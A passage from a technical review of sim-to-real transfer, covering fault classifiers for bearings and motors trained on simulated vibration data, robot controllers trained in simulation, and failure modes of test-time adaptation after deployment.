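where δ is how far the two surfaces press into each other and K depends on their shape and material. Over a pit, δ falls and the ball loses part of its load, which returns abruptly at the far edge. Halving δ reduces the force by 65%.

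A multibody model calculates the motion of every moving part. In *Development of Bearing Fault Detection Models using Multibody Simulation Training Data*, Giraudo, Di Maggio and colleagues (2026) modelled a large spherical roller bearing with two rings, a cage and 38 rollers. They represented each raceway as a cloud of points and simulated a pit by moving some of the points radially. They left out damage to the rollers because they had not validated their contact model for it. Finite-element models also divide the metal into small pieces and calculate how each one deforms. They can include the resonances of a housing, but they take much more computing time.

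Modelling a bearing in more detail does not add the effects of the structure and equipment around it. Giraudo and colleagues used the acceleration of the outer ring as the simulated sensor signal, but the real accelerometers sat on the bearing supports. Wang, Taal and Fink (2021), in *Integrating Expert Knowledge with Domain Adaptation for Unsupervised Fault Diagnosis*, point out that bearing models typically ignore other rotating equipment nearby.

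Simulated damage is also too regular. Braig and colleagues gave all their faults the same severity. Giraudo and colleagues compared a simulated inner-ring fault with a real one and found that the real envelope had duller, less even peaks. The real fault was a neatly machined pit 2 mm wide and 0.5 mm deep, so natural damage would probably differ even more from the simulation.

### Why one correction may not suit every fault

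A simulator's errors can affect some classes more than others. For example, simulating an inner-ring pit also requires reproducing the changing load on the pit and the changing path from it to the sensor. Wang, Taal and Fink compared a synthetic inner-ring fault signal with a real one from CWRU. The real signal had more sidebands, lacked one of the expected multiples of the fault frequency, and had peaks at slightly higher frequencies than calculated.

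Suppose that a single feature measures the strength of the shocks, that real recordings vary around their class average with a standard deviation of 1, and that the simulator exaggerates only inner-ring faults:

| Class | Simulated average | Real average |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 | 0 |
| Inner-ring damage | 9 | 3 |
| Outer-ring damage | 12 | 12 |

A classifier with thresholds halfway between the simulated averages, at 4.5 and 10.5, labels 93% of real inner-ring faults as healthy. Subtracting 6 from every simulated value corrects the inner-ring average but moves the lower threshold to −1.5, so the classifier reports inner-ring damage in 93% of healthy recordings. Dividing every simulated value by 3 also corrects the inner-ring average. However, the averages for the two kinds of damage are then 1 unit apart instead of 3, and the classifier labels 31% of real inner-ring faults as outer-ring.

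Moving only the inner-ring class puts the thresholds at 1.5 and 7.5, and the classifier then gets 93% of inner-ring faults right. But the engineer must know which real recordings contain inner-ring damage. Without labels, a class-specific method has to rely on the classifier's own predictions, which in this example are wrong for 93% of the inner-ring recordings.

There is little evidence that gaps differ this much in practice. In *Digital Twin-Driven Adaptive Sim-to-Real Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that global alignment fails because each fault type has its own gap. But they measured nearly the same gap, 1.23 to 1.24, for all three fault classes along the direction in which the features varied most. If the gaps also point the same way, a single shift could close all three along that direction.

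### Training on simulated faults alone

Giraudo and colleagues trained a very small network only on simulated signals to distinguish healthy samples from damaged ones using 23 summary features. They filtered each signal to a band chosen on simulated data, computed its envelope, and cut it into overlapping samples of about 1.2 seconds. After training on 697 simulated samples, the network classified 3,851 real ones, recorded at similar speeds and loads.

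The network classified 91.2% of the healthy samples and 84.5% of the damaged ones correctly, for an overall accuracy of about 87%. Labelling every sample "damaged" would have scored 63%. Most of the errors were on inner-ring faults at low speed, where the shocks are weak. The network's confidence on healthy samples also fell slightly as the speed rose, perhaps because the simulator does not reproduce the way a real healthy machine vibrates more at higher speeds.

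Bearing signatures cannot have inflated this result, because the team used no real recordings in training. They averaged accuracy over 100 resampled training sets and 100 resampled test sets, but resampling windows does not show how accuracy would vary on other bearings. They also did not train the same network on real faults, so the accuracy lost by using simulated ones is unknown.

Giraudo and colleagues used the real data in one step of the procedure, when they scaled each feature by its mean and standard deviation separately for the simulated and the real samples. This works when both sets contain similar shares of damaged samples, and here the shares were 71% and 63%.

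On a machine that has supplied only healthy recordings, the same scaling could cause many false alarms. For a feature that separates the simulated classes cleanly, scaling puts simulated healthy samples about 1.5 standard deviations below zero and damaged ones about 0.6 above, so the threshold falls near −0.45. Real samples from a healthy machine would centre on zero, and about two thirds of them would exceed the threshold and be classified as damaged. Scaling the simulated and real sets by their healthy samples alone would avoid this.

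Braig and colleagues tried to reduce the gap by adjusting m, k and c until the simulated response matched the acceleration measured as a roller passed over an outer-ring fault. This makes the simulator more realistic, but it requires measurements from at least one real fault, because a healthy bearing produces no separate shocks to fit. Without a fault, an engineer can still measure the housing's resonances by striking it with an instrumented hammer.

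Even after this fitting, networks trained only on simulated data reached 49 to 60% accuracy on four classes, where guessing would give 25%. The choice of inputs may partly explain the low accuracy. Braig and colleagues used four measures of signal size and shape, along with speed and load, and deliberately excluded anything based on fault frequencies. This discarded the timing of the shocks, which a simple simulator reproduces best. *Zero-fault-shot learning for bearing spall type classification by hybrid approach* used physics-based features and reached at least 98%. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but improving the features may take less work than building a more detailed simulator.

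Without real faults, nobody can check which of these simulators is good enough for a particular machine. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (Fink, Nejjar and colleagues, 2025) lists difficult validation and simulator accuracy among the main limitations of simulation-to-real training.

### Adding simulated shocks to healthy recordings

An engineer can avoid simulating the background by recording it. Wang, Taal and Fink generate a fault signal as

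x(t) = Σᵢ Aᵢ s(t − iT) + βn(t)

where n is a real recording of a healthy bearing, s is the shape of one shock and T is the time between shocks. The weight β varies at random between 0.25 and 2, so the training data include both clear and faint faults. Each shock is a smooth pulse that lasts 5% of T. The path to the sensor is unknown, so the team spread the pulse's energy over almost the whole frequency range instead of choosing a resonance.

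For an inner-ring fault, the strength of the shocks varies as the shaft turns:

Aᵢ = γ Σₖ αₖ cos(2πkiT/Q)

Q is the time for one turn, γ adds random variation of about 10%, and the weights α are 1, 0.76, 0.38, 0.11 and 0.05. With these weights, a shock in the middle of the load zone is about four times as strong as one on the opposite side. The team chose typical values and did not tune them on real faults.

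Wang, Taal and Fink tested the method on four CWRU classes, using envelope spectra rescaled by shaft speed. A network trained on the synthetic faults averaged 59.6% accuracy over the four classes. Accuracy rose to 82.6% when they added unlabelled real recordings, including recordings of faults, and aligned the features with DANN.

The improvement shrank when faults became rarer in the unlabelled data. With only 12 recordings of ball faults and 1,200 of every other class, DANN's accuracy fell to 71.1%. The team's method, which resembles CDAN but also blends the features of different recordings, still reached 82.3%. In a harder test, the unlabelled data contained 1,200 healthy recordings, 120 with outer-ring faults, 60 with inner-ring faults and 12 with ball faults. DANN's accuracy was 72.6%, and the new method's was again 82.3%. Even in this test, 14% of the recordings were faulty, far more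 than most factories would have.

Both the synthetic faults and the real test data drew on CWRU's one pair of healthy bearings, so healthy recordings were probably easier to recognise than they would be on a new machine. The synthetic faults contain little information beyond the calculated fault frequencies and sidebands, so a fair baseline without simulation would be a simple rule that detects peaks at those frequencies. The CWRU experiments compare the method only with other networks.

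The paper also applies the method to field data from wind-turbine generators. Such data are rare in this literature. Experts labelled the recordings using maintenance records and customer feedback. About two thirds of the recordings contain a fault, so they do not represent the faults in an ordinary fleet either.

Kavianpour, Kavianpour and Ramezani (2024), in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning and Partial Transfer Learning for Bearing Fault Diagnosis*, use the same method when some simulated faults never occur on the target machine. They weight each simulated class by its average predicted probability on the target recordings. The drawback is that rare faults also get little weight. If a target has 1,200 healthy recordings and 24 with one kind of fault, even perfect predictions would give that fault a weight of only 0.02, almost the same as for an absent fault.

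In *Fault Diagnosis using eXplainable AI* (2022), Brito, Susto and colleagues extended the idea to other machine faults. They imitated an unbalanced rotor by adding a sine wave at the shaft frequency to a healthy recording, and misalignment by adding waves at one, two and three times that frequency. For bearing faults, they added repeated impacts. A CNN trained on the resulting spectra chose among seven conditions, even if some were not possible on the test machine. The comparison networks were trained on labelled real faults.

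| Test machine | Synthetic faults added to healthy signals | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing run until it failed | 98.1% | 98.1% |
| Gearbox | 92.5% | 98.9% |
| Rig with unbalance, misalignment or looseness | 95.5% | 99.8% |

The gearbox was the hardest case. The network scored 92.5%, but 832 of the 911 test recordings had a gear fault, so always answering "gear fault" would have scored 91.3%. However, the network also recognised 91% of the healthy recordings, and always answering "gear fault" would have recognised none of them.

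The networks trained on real faults had an easier test. Brito and colleagues randomly split the real recordings, 70% for training and 30% for testing, so recordings of the same damaged part were in both sets. The networks trained on synthetic faults were trained without any recordings of the damaged parts. On new machines, using synthetic faults instead of real ones could therefore reduce performance by less than the table shows, although the healthy signals in training and testing still came from the same machine.

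Performance was worst when the team used fully artificial signals with no real background. It was also low and unstable with only one or two healthy recordings, and levelled off at about 15 recordings. Each score in the table is the best result from trying several numbers of healthy recordings, and a user without test labels could not have known which number to choose.

### Combining simulation with scarce real faults

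When some labelled faults are available, simulated data is useful only if it improves on training with those faults alone. Braig and colleagues tested this on two rigs with three types of bearing. They made ten one-second recordings for each available combination of rig, bearing type, fault, speed and load, and simulated the same number. The table shows the percentage accuracy on real recordings for three types of network, the last being a CNN designed for longer sequences.

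| Training | MLP | CNN | Temporal CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data only | 49.2 | 59.7 | 55.4 |
| Simulated data, aligned with unlabelled real data by DANN | 49.4 | 56.7 | 52.5 |
| Labelled real data only | 91.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| Simulated data, then fine-tuning on labelled real data | 92.3 | 92.8 | 88.4 |

Pretraining on simulated data added 0.8 to 2.0 points. When the team kept only two real recordings per combination, the gain grew to 3.4 points for the MLP and 7.7 for the CNN, but was only 0.2 for the temporal CNN. The larger gains are plausible, but their size is uncertain because each test covered only about ten recordings per bearing type and the repeated random splits reused the same small set.

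The comparison is fair in that both approaches used the same real data. However, Braig and colleagues split the recordings at random, so the same bearings appeared in both the training and test data. The networks trained only on real data could therefore rely on each bearing's signature, which would leave little for simulated data to improve. Simulated data might help more on new bearings, but this experiment did not test that.

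Fine-tuning also erased much of what the CNN had learned from the simulator. Its accuracy on simulated test data fell from 97% after training on simulation alone to 55% after fine-tuning. A CNN trained only on real data scored 43% on the simulated data.

DANN gave no clear benefit here, although it had added 23 points in the balanced test by Wang, Taal and Fink. Class proportions cannot explain the difference, because Braig and colleagues had nearly the same mix of faults in both sets. The type of input is a more likely reason. In a speed-corrected envelope spectrum, simulated and real faults have peaks in almost the same places. With measures of signal size, the order of the classes may differ between the simulator and the rig, so alignment could match one fault with another. *A domain adaptation neural network for digital twin-supported fault diagnosis* (2025) extends the use of DANN beyond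 bearings, applying it between a simulated robot and a real one with injected failures.

### Moving the simulated data towards the real data

The clearest gain over the same real data comes from a motor. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-to-Reality Domain Adaptation for Motor Fault Detection*, estimated eccentricity, which is how far the rotor sits off-centre as a percentage of the normal air gap. For a rotor displaced in a fixed direction, their simulator sets the gap at angle φ to

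g(φ) = g₀(K − δ cos φ)

where g₀ is the nominal gap, δ the eccentricity and K a standard correction factor. From the gap it calculates the motor's currents. The team simulated 14 levels from 5 to 70%, and measured a real motor at six. Two of the real levels, 7.1 and 57.3%, were available for training, and the other four served as the test.

Ji and colleagues reduced each current signal to 11 statistics, then used either CORAL or optimal transport to move the simulated statistics towards the real ones. The table gives the typical error (root-mean-square) in percentage points of eccentricity. The last row is calculated from the test levels.

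| Training data | No load | Load of 3.5 newton-metres |
|---|---|---|
| Two real levels only | 9.21 | 10.69 |
| Simulation only | 6.76 | 21.92 |
| Simulation aligned by CORAL, with the two real levels | 6.20 | 6.01 |
| Simulation aligned by optimal transport, with the two real levels | 5.65 | 5.59 |
| Always answering 32.2%, midway between the two real levels | 12.1 | 12.1 |

Under load, the model trained on unaligned simulation did worse than always giving the same answer, and alignment cut its error by about three quarters. The model trained only on real data beat the constant answer by only 1.4 points. It fitted a flexible curve to two distant levels with no data between them, and a straight line might have done better. Simulation suits this task because it can fill in the levels between the two measurements.

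The real training data did not include the four test severities, so the split is a valid test of estimating new severities on the same motor. It gives no evidence about performance on another motor, whose windings and supply could change the currents in other ways.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also adapt the simulated features, but use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a reward. Each action sets a scale and a shift for the simulated features. The reward increases as the MMD between simulated and real features falls. It also increases as the class centres move apart, which discourages corrections that merge the classes. However, the program receives only the overall averages and spreads of the features, and the published equation applies the same scale and shift to every simulated recording in a batch, so the correction as written is still global.

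On XJTU-SY, a dataset from bearings run to failure, accuracy was 80.3% without alignment, 82.0% with ordinary MMD and 88.1% with reinforcement learning. Further changes to training raised it to 90.5%. Real recordings made up 45% of the fault data used for this final training, and the paper does not report the accuracy of training on those recordings without simulated data. Accuracy depended on their share, rising from 81.7% at 10% to 90.7% at 70%.

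The windows overlapped by three quarters, and the paper doesn't say that the data were split by bearing, so nearly identical windows may have been in both the training and test sets. All the results also come from one random seed.

Wang, Chen and colleagues then froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on labelled CWRU data. The complete model scored 92.8%, but a network with random weights scored 89.1%, which suggests that the test was easy. Pretraining on simulated signals lowered the score to 86.1%, and after the reinforcement-learning step it was 85.5%. On a slowly turning slewing bearing, pretraining on simulated signals raised the score from 74.4% with random weights to 78.0%, but the reinforcement-learning step again did not improve it.

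## Robot controllers trained in simulation

A robot controller, or policy, reads the sensors and commands the motors many times a second, and each command changes what the sensors measure next. Its mistakes therefore affect its later inputs, unlike those of a fault classifier. Developers often train policies by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where a fall can't damage a robot.

### How errors build up and how feedback limits them

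If the simulator is wrong by 1 mm at every step, a robot carrying out a fixed list of commands will be 10 cm off its intended movement after 100 steps, because the errors add up. A balancing robot does worse, because a lean grows by itself. If each step also enlarges the existing deviation by 5%, the total after 100 steps is 2.6 metres, which means the robot has fallen over.

A policy that measures the deviation and removes a share k of it at each step gives

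e(t+1) = (1 − k) e(t) + d

and the deviation settles at d/k. With k = 0.2 that is 5 mm, however long the movement lasts. But feedback needs fresh measurements. A policy that removes half of the measured deviation remains stable if its measurements are two steps old. If they are three steps old, it keeps correcting errors that have already gone, and the robot swings further each time.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, therefore separate the reality gap, which is the difference between simulator and world, from the performance gap

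|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where J is the total reward that policy π can expect. With good feedback, the performance gap can be small even if the simulator is crude. It is also zero for a policy that fails equally badly in both places, so the real score matters too. Training tends to widen the gap, because it searches for whatever earns the most simulated reward, including behaviour that works only because of an error in the simulator.

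### Where simulators go wrong

Aljalbout and colleagues list many sources of error. These four matter for most robots:

| Source | Usual simplification | Possible result on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Objects touch at single points and obey a simple friction law | An object slips out of a grasp that held in simulation |
| Actuators | Motors deliver the commanded torque at once | Fast movements become jerky or unstable |
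| Delay | Messages arrive on time | The robot freezes or slows down |
| Sensing | Noise is random and has a fixed strength | The policy fails when noise depends on the surface or the robot's motion |

*A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) reports that an earlier system had set the friction coefficient of its gripper pads to 100, so a pad pressing with 1 newton could resist a sideways pull of 100 newtons. Almost any grasp then worked in simulation, including physically implausible ones. Lowering the coefficient to 2 reduced the problem, but at 1.5 or less the policies did not train stably, because the unrealistic friction had been making the task easy enough to learn.

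Researchers often name a cause for the gap between simulation and reality without testing it. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot hands, calls most writing on the gap "attribution without measurement". When researchers did identify the cause, it was usually perception or actuation, and seldom contact. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) fits this pattern because the most effective measure it tested was training with some joint commands randomly out of date, which imitates motor lag and missed messages.

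### Domain randomisation

Training with random delays is an example of domain randomisation. The developer draws the simulator's parameters ξ, such as masses, friction and motor strength, from a distribution p, and looks for the policy with the highest average reward:

maximise over π: E_{ξ∼p} [ J(π, ξ) ]

A controller can be trained on many varied simulated robots, so that the real robot should resemble one of them. Drone navigation was one of the first uses of this method, in 2016, and it later contributed to successes with robot hands and four-legged robots.

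The developer has to choose how wide p should be. Suppose a motor delivers a share g of the commanded push u, and the task needs a push of 1. The single command with the smallest average squared error is

u = E[g] / E[g²]

If g is always 1, the best command is 1. If training draws g evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the best command is 0.92, and for a range from 0 to 2 it is 0.75. On a real motor with g = 1, these two commands give a push that is 8% and 25% too weak, respectively. A policy that uses the robot's recent motion can estimate g and adjust its commands, so it need not weaken them this much.

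*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges for a walking humanoid. The error in forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow range, 0.20 with the middle one and 0.27 with the wide one. Sideways speed and turning hardly changed. In *HuMBLE* (2026), training conditions were too uniform, and the policy learned to walk with stiff ankles. This caused no trouble in simulation, but the real robot often stumbled when a foot landed at an unusual angle. Training on rough ground reduced the problem.

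### System identification

Developers can also measure the robot, so that they need not cover every possibility. In system identification, they record real movements, replay the same commands in the simulator, and choose the parameters that minimise

Σ ‖x(t+1) − f(x(t), u(t); ξ)‖²

where x is the robot's recorded state, u the command and f the simulator's prediction.

Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, did this for a four-legged robot with a 4.7 kg load mounted low at the rear of its body. They compared recorded and simulated clips of up to two seconds, because very short clips hide errors that build up slowly. Their simulator also included motors that weaken near their limit:

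τ = κ tanh(τ_commanded / κ)

With κ = 25 newton-metres, a command of 25 newton-metres produces only 19. In a second stage, software picked the movements that should reveal the most about the parameters. The table gives errors on real robots, relative to those of a policy trained with ordinary randomisation in a simulator that already included the load.

| Task | Randomisation ranges nearly doubled | Identified parameters | Identified with chosen movements |
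|---|---|---|---|
| Forward jump | 1.75 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Jump with a turn | 1.40 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Following speed commands | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Following tilt commands | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Following speed commands (humanoid) | 1.10 | 0.87 | |

Wider randomisation made the jumps much worse but helped with tilting, so no single range suits every task. Identification helped everywhere, although the fitted parameters were partly wrong. The fitted mass rose by only 2.4 kg, about half the real load, while some values for resistance to rotation rose more than the load could explain. Identification can still help in this case because several combinations of parameters can produce nearly the same motion, and only the motion has to be right for the policy to work.

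The form of the motor model also affected the error on the forward jump. Multiplying every torque by a constant made the error 30% larger than with ideal motors, while using the curve above, with a separate κ for each type of joint, made it 45% smaller.

### Learning the simulator's error

Some errors have no parameter to adjust. A residual model is a network that learns the difference between simulator and robot. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation* (2025) trains one to change the simulated motor command a by an amount μ, so that

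f_sim(x, a + μ) ≈ f_real(x, a)

The training target is the recorded motion, so the robot needs no torque sensors.

*Contact-UAN* (Fey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended this to a humanoid with 29 joints, using 6.5 minutes of real walking. Each replay has to start with the right forces under the feet, or the network will learn to compensate for the wrong ones. In the paper's simulator, raising the robot by 2 mm roughly halved the force between foot and floor, so the paper estimated the starting position from the joint and motion sensors. The network takes in only the last 60 milliseconds of each joint's motion, which limits overfitting. It never runs on the robot.

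The new running policy used 20% less torque than the baseline at similar speeds, in five trials at each of three speeds. At 3 metres per second, the baseline overheated the motors within seconds, while the new policy kept running. When the robot had to pull with a set force, the error fell by 43%, in four trials per force. After extra training for height, the baseline jumping policy failed on landing and the new one succeeded.

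However, the baseline policies, unlike the new ones, also trained with randomised robot parameters, so some of the saving in torque may come from dropping the randomisation. A separate test supports the residual model itself. When Fey and colleagues replayed identical running commands in both simulators, the model cut the error in total torque by 69%, although it had been trained only on walking.

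*Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) learns the dynamics of the whole robot from a limited batch of real data. The policy then trains inside the learned model for conditions outside the original randomised range, without further real-world trials.

### Correcting the policy on the real robot

A residual can also correct the policy's commands. Guo, Akinola and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SPARR* on ten assembly tasks in which a robot arm pushes a plug into a socket. Their policies succeeded more than 99% of the time in simulation, but much less often on the real robot. For each task, they collected 20 successful real attempts and then let the robot practise for half an hour while a second network learned to adjust the commands.

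Success rose to between 95 and 100%, with 20 test attempts per task. Across four of the tasks, successes rose from 60 to 79 out of 80 attempts. For a single task, a rise from 16 to 20 out of 20 would be weak evidence of improvement, because the 95% confidence intervals (58 to 92% and 84 to 100%) overlap. Improvement across the tasks is much harder to explain by chance.

Part of the gain comes from better sensing, because the second network received camera images and the first did not. In a test with displaced sockets, a version without images did clearly worse. The method also needs a policy trained in simulation that already works some of the time. Another method, which learned from the same number of successful attempts and half an hour of practice but had no such policy to build on, performed poorly.

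### Training on simulated and real data together

Many manipulation policies learn by imitating demonstrations, which a person usually records by steering the robot remotely. Software can turn a few dozen simulated demonstrations into thousands. Joint training, or co-training, minimises

L = α L_sim + (1 − α) L_real

where α is the weight on simulated data.

In *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained controllers on real and simulated demonstrations together, for six tasks with a robot arm and a humanoid. They had 20 to 50 real demonstrations per task and thousands of simulated ones. Average success rose from 45% with real data alone to 83% with both. Success at one task, closing a cupboard door, rose from 10% to 100%, and without that task the average rose from 52% to 80%. Each score is the best of three versions saved during training, with 10 to 36 attempts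 per version, so both averages are somewhat too high.

On one task, with 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, the best α was 0.99. That is close to the 0.98 that pooling all the demonstrations would give. Raising α further reduced success from 95% to as low as 60%. Success on the same task also fell, to 70%, when the simulator used its default camera view instead of one close to the real camera's.

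*Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning* (2025) also compared co-training with fine-tuning. The success rate was 93% with co-training, 77% with fine-tuning (training on simulation first and real data afterwards), and 73% with real data alone. Fine-tuning may have erased some of what the policy had learned in simulation, as it did for the bearing classifiers of Braig and colleagues.

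Other results are weaker. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), policies trained on 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 32 of 60 attempts across three tasks, compared with 28 when only 400 simulated demonstrations were used. On the first task, even the better mixture did worse than simulated data alone. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), one type of policy never succeeded on two tasks with difficult contact, whatever the mixture of real and simulated data. With more simulated data, another type's success rate rose from 60 to 80% on one task and from 30 to 50% on the other.

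### Why walking has transferred better than handling objects

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) says that simulation has revolutionised legged walking, but that turning an object within a robot's hand remains difficult. This is probably partly because walking depends mostly on the robot's own body, which changes little from day to day. A few minutes of data can be enough to model its motors, and the robot can correct a badly placed foot with its next step. A robot hand has to handle objects of unknown shape, weight and friction, often has to locate them by camera, and may not get a second chance after dropping one.

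Transfer to real robots is improving for contact-rich tasks, however. *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trained policies entirely in simulation to push pegs into holes with a clearance of 0.02 mm, randomising friction, the arm's stiffness and the sensor errors. On the real robot, policies that used force sensors in the fingertips succeeded in 75 of 80 attempts, compared with 45 of 80 for policies without them.

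When the team gave the robot a hole position that was wrong by up to 3 mm, the scores were 38 and 31 out of 45, a difference that could still be due to chance. One policy trained on a hexagonal peg succeeded in 95% of attempts on eight new tasks. But each insertion began with the peg already in the gripper, and in the precision tests a person had guided the arm by hand to record the hole's position. The robot therefore did not have to solve the perception problems that often cause trouble elsewhere.

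A developer of fault classifiers can easily use randomisation, since it needs no real data, but checking the range is harder. Sobanbabu and colleagues could see that theirs was too wide because the real robot jumped badly, and the robot in Guo and colleagues' study could try again within seconds and check from its own position whether the plug was in. A maintenance team can't keep damaging bearings to test a classifier, and it may not learn whether an alarm was right until someone removes the bearing. The classifier also has no feedback loop to limit its errors. A robot that leans too far can measure the lean and step sideways, but a classifier that mistakes a damaged bearing for a healthy one receives another similar recording and will probably make the same mistake again.

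## Drift and errors after deployment

A classifier that works on the day of installation can fail later because the machine and its sensors keep changing. An accelerometer loses sensitivity with age, cold weather thickens the oil, and staff replace a bearing with one of another make. Ma, Flanigan and Bergés (2025), in *Digital Twin Technologies in Predictive Maintenance*, treat sensor drift, changes in the surroundings and human activity as separate errors, each with its own normal distribution. But comparing a real reading with a simulated one gives only the sum of these errors, so it cannot show which has grown or whether the difference comes from damage. Their test, on a model of a footbridge, used only simulated readings.

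An engineer can let the model adapt to the signals it receives, or leave it unchanged and watch for signs that it has stopped working.

### Updating a model while it runs

Test-time adaptation changes a model during use, with only the unlabelled recordings it is diagnosing. The simplest kind changes the batch-normalisation layers. For each internal feature h, called a channel, such a layer computes

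h′ = γ(h − μ)/σ + β

During training, the network's batch normalization layers learn a scale γ and a shift β, and store an average mean μ and standard deviation σ of their inputs. After deployment, adaptive batch normalization (AdaBN) can replace the stored μ and σ with those of each new batch of recordings.

A method called TENT recomputes the batch-normalization mean and variance from each incoming batch, then adjusts the scale and shift parameters, γ and β, by one small step in the direction that lowers the entropy of the predictions. This makes the model more confident with each batch. Any mistakes in the adjustments accumulate, so some developers restore the original weights at regular intervals.

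Test-time adaptation works well on shuffled photographs. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested an image classifier on 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five strengths. Updating μ and σ raised average accuracy by 12.2 percentage points and TENT raised it by 13.3, so most of TENT's gain came from updating these two statistics. Each method lowered accuracy in 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions, mostly mild ones in which the original model was already at least 90% accurate.

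### How normalisation can erase a fault

Those batches contained 200 images from ten classes. A batch from a motor usually contains one class, because the bearing is either healthy or damaged for the whole batch.

Suppose a channel's value, h, averages 1 on healthy windows and 2 on faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each class. The training data had equal numbers of both, so the stored mean is 1.5, and the network flags a window as faulty if h is above that mean. It classifies 99.4% of windows correctly.

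If the software now subtracts each batch's own mean, a healthy batch averages 1 − 1 = 0 and a faulty batch averages 2 − 2 = 0. Dividing by σ does not help, because both batches have the same spread. The network flags half the windows in both batches, so its output does not change when the bearing fails. Adding a few faulty windows to a healthy batch hardly helps. If one window in 50 is faulty, the mean is 1.02, and 46% of the healthy windows are still above it.

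Updating the mean slowly still hides the fault. Suppose the engineer stores the healthy mean of 1, flags windows more than 0.5 above the stored value, and moves that value halfway towards the current average every week. If wear raises the channel by 0.1 a week, the gap between the current average and the stored value settles at 0.2, where each update removes 0.1 and wear adds it back. The average window then never reaches the threshold, however bad the damage becomes.

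Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* that adaptation can sharply raise a real network's error rate when the mix of classes changes. They changed only the mix of classes in a stream of ordinary photographs. The error rate was 7.8% without adaptation, 77.8% with updated statistics and 76.3% with TENT, even though the team used the true labels to choose TENT's settings. On noisy photographs, a bad choice of step size and number of steps lowered TENT's accuracy by up to 59 points.

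*Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) had already found a partial remedy. Accuracy stayed high even on data from a single class if the last 16 of the network's 37 normalisation layers kept their stored statistics. Early layers mostly respond to general properties of the input, while later ones represent the classes. In a fault classifier, however, even the first layer may carry information about the class, because signal strength can indicate damage.

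Newer methods can adapt to one recording at a time, so they don't need a mixed batch, but the gain can be small. In *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025), accuracy on a set of unusual images rose from 41.8% to 43.5% when the method adapted to one image at a time, and larger batches added almost nothing. Which method performs best also depends on the order in which the data arrives. *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports that the method with the highest accuracy on random batches of video clips fell far behind another when each batch contained only one class.

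### Collapse and resets

TENT can also fail on a motor that stays healthy for months, because it can lower the entropy by making the network call everything healthy. This is an example of what researchers call collapse, in which the model assigns nearly all inputs to a few classes and becomes less accurate than it was before adaptation.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, tested leading adaptation methods on streams of 7.5 million images with gradually changing corruption, and all but one collapsed. Average accuracy across these and two shorter tests was 20.5% without adaptation, 28.9% with updated statistics alone and 9.2% with TENT. The best result, 37.9%, came from a method that restored the original weights every 1,000 batches.

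Resetting a model also erases what it had correctly learned. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports large drops in accuracy right after each reset. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) therefore proposes resetting only when predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than their recent average, starting with the layers nearest the output. On the hardest streams, one adaptive method scored 12.5% by itself, 15.4% with regular resets and 22.2% with the proposed resets.

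Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a model's predictions can concentrate on a few classes because the model has collapsed or because the data stream really contains few classes. They found that unnecessary resets did no harm on images. On a motor, the greater danger is a missed reset, because a model that has collapsed into always predicting "healthy" gives the same output on a healthy motor as one that is working correctly.

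### Tests on machine data

*Fault Diagnosis of Dynamic Systems Under Unknown Operating Conditions* includes a more realistic test, in which a gearbox or motor runs without a fault for the first half of the stream and with one fault after that. The torque changes twice during the stream. Successive windows overlap by 98%, so a batch of 256 windows covers only 0.4 seconds and nearly always contains a single class.

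The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ball fault in the motor. The training data covered torques up to 30 newton-metres. The first two figures without adaptation are calculated from the paper's averages.

| Torque | State of the motor | No adaptation | TENT (all weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 newton-metres | Healthy | 76 | 85 |
| 40 newton-metres | Healthy, then ball fault | 79 | 53 |
| 15 newton-metres | Ball fault | 100 | 99.9 |

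TENT improved the results while the motor was healthy but did badly once the fault began. If about half of the windows in the middle row were healthy, 53% is roughly what a network would score by calling them all healthy. But TENT raised accuracy at 40 newton-metres for the other two motor faults. Over all faults, it raised average accuracy from 81.0 to 82.8% on the motor and from 81.5 to 81.8% on the gearbox.

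The paper's own method averaged 90.7% on the motor and 91.8% on the gearbox. A frozen copy of the original model labels the incoming windows, and a second copy learns only from those labeled with more than 90% confidence that also resemble the previous 50 in their response to the operating condition. The method also trains the model differently before installation, so the adaptation may account for only part of its lead.

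A stream can also contain signals unrelated to the task. In *Beyond Clean Data*, Wang, Wang and Gao (2026) mixed Paderborn recordings with an equal number of foreign or disturbed signals, then measured macro-F1 on the Paderborn recordings alone. RoTTA scored 91 when the added signals were designed to disrupt adaptation, but 37 when they were ball faults from CWRU. SoTTA scored 81 with every type of added signal. Wang, Wang and Gao's own extension of ACCUP scored 92 to 94. The comparison has no unadapted model, so it does not show which methods helped. In most factories, foreign signals would make up far less than half the stream, though a misrouted sensor cable could cause this.

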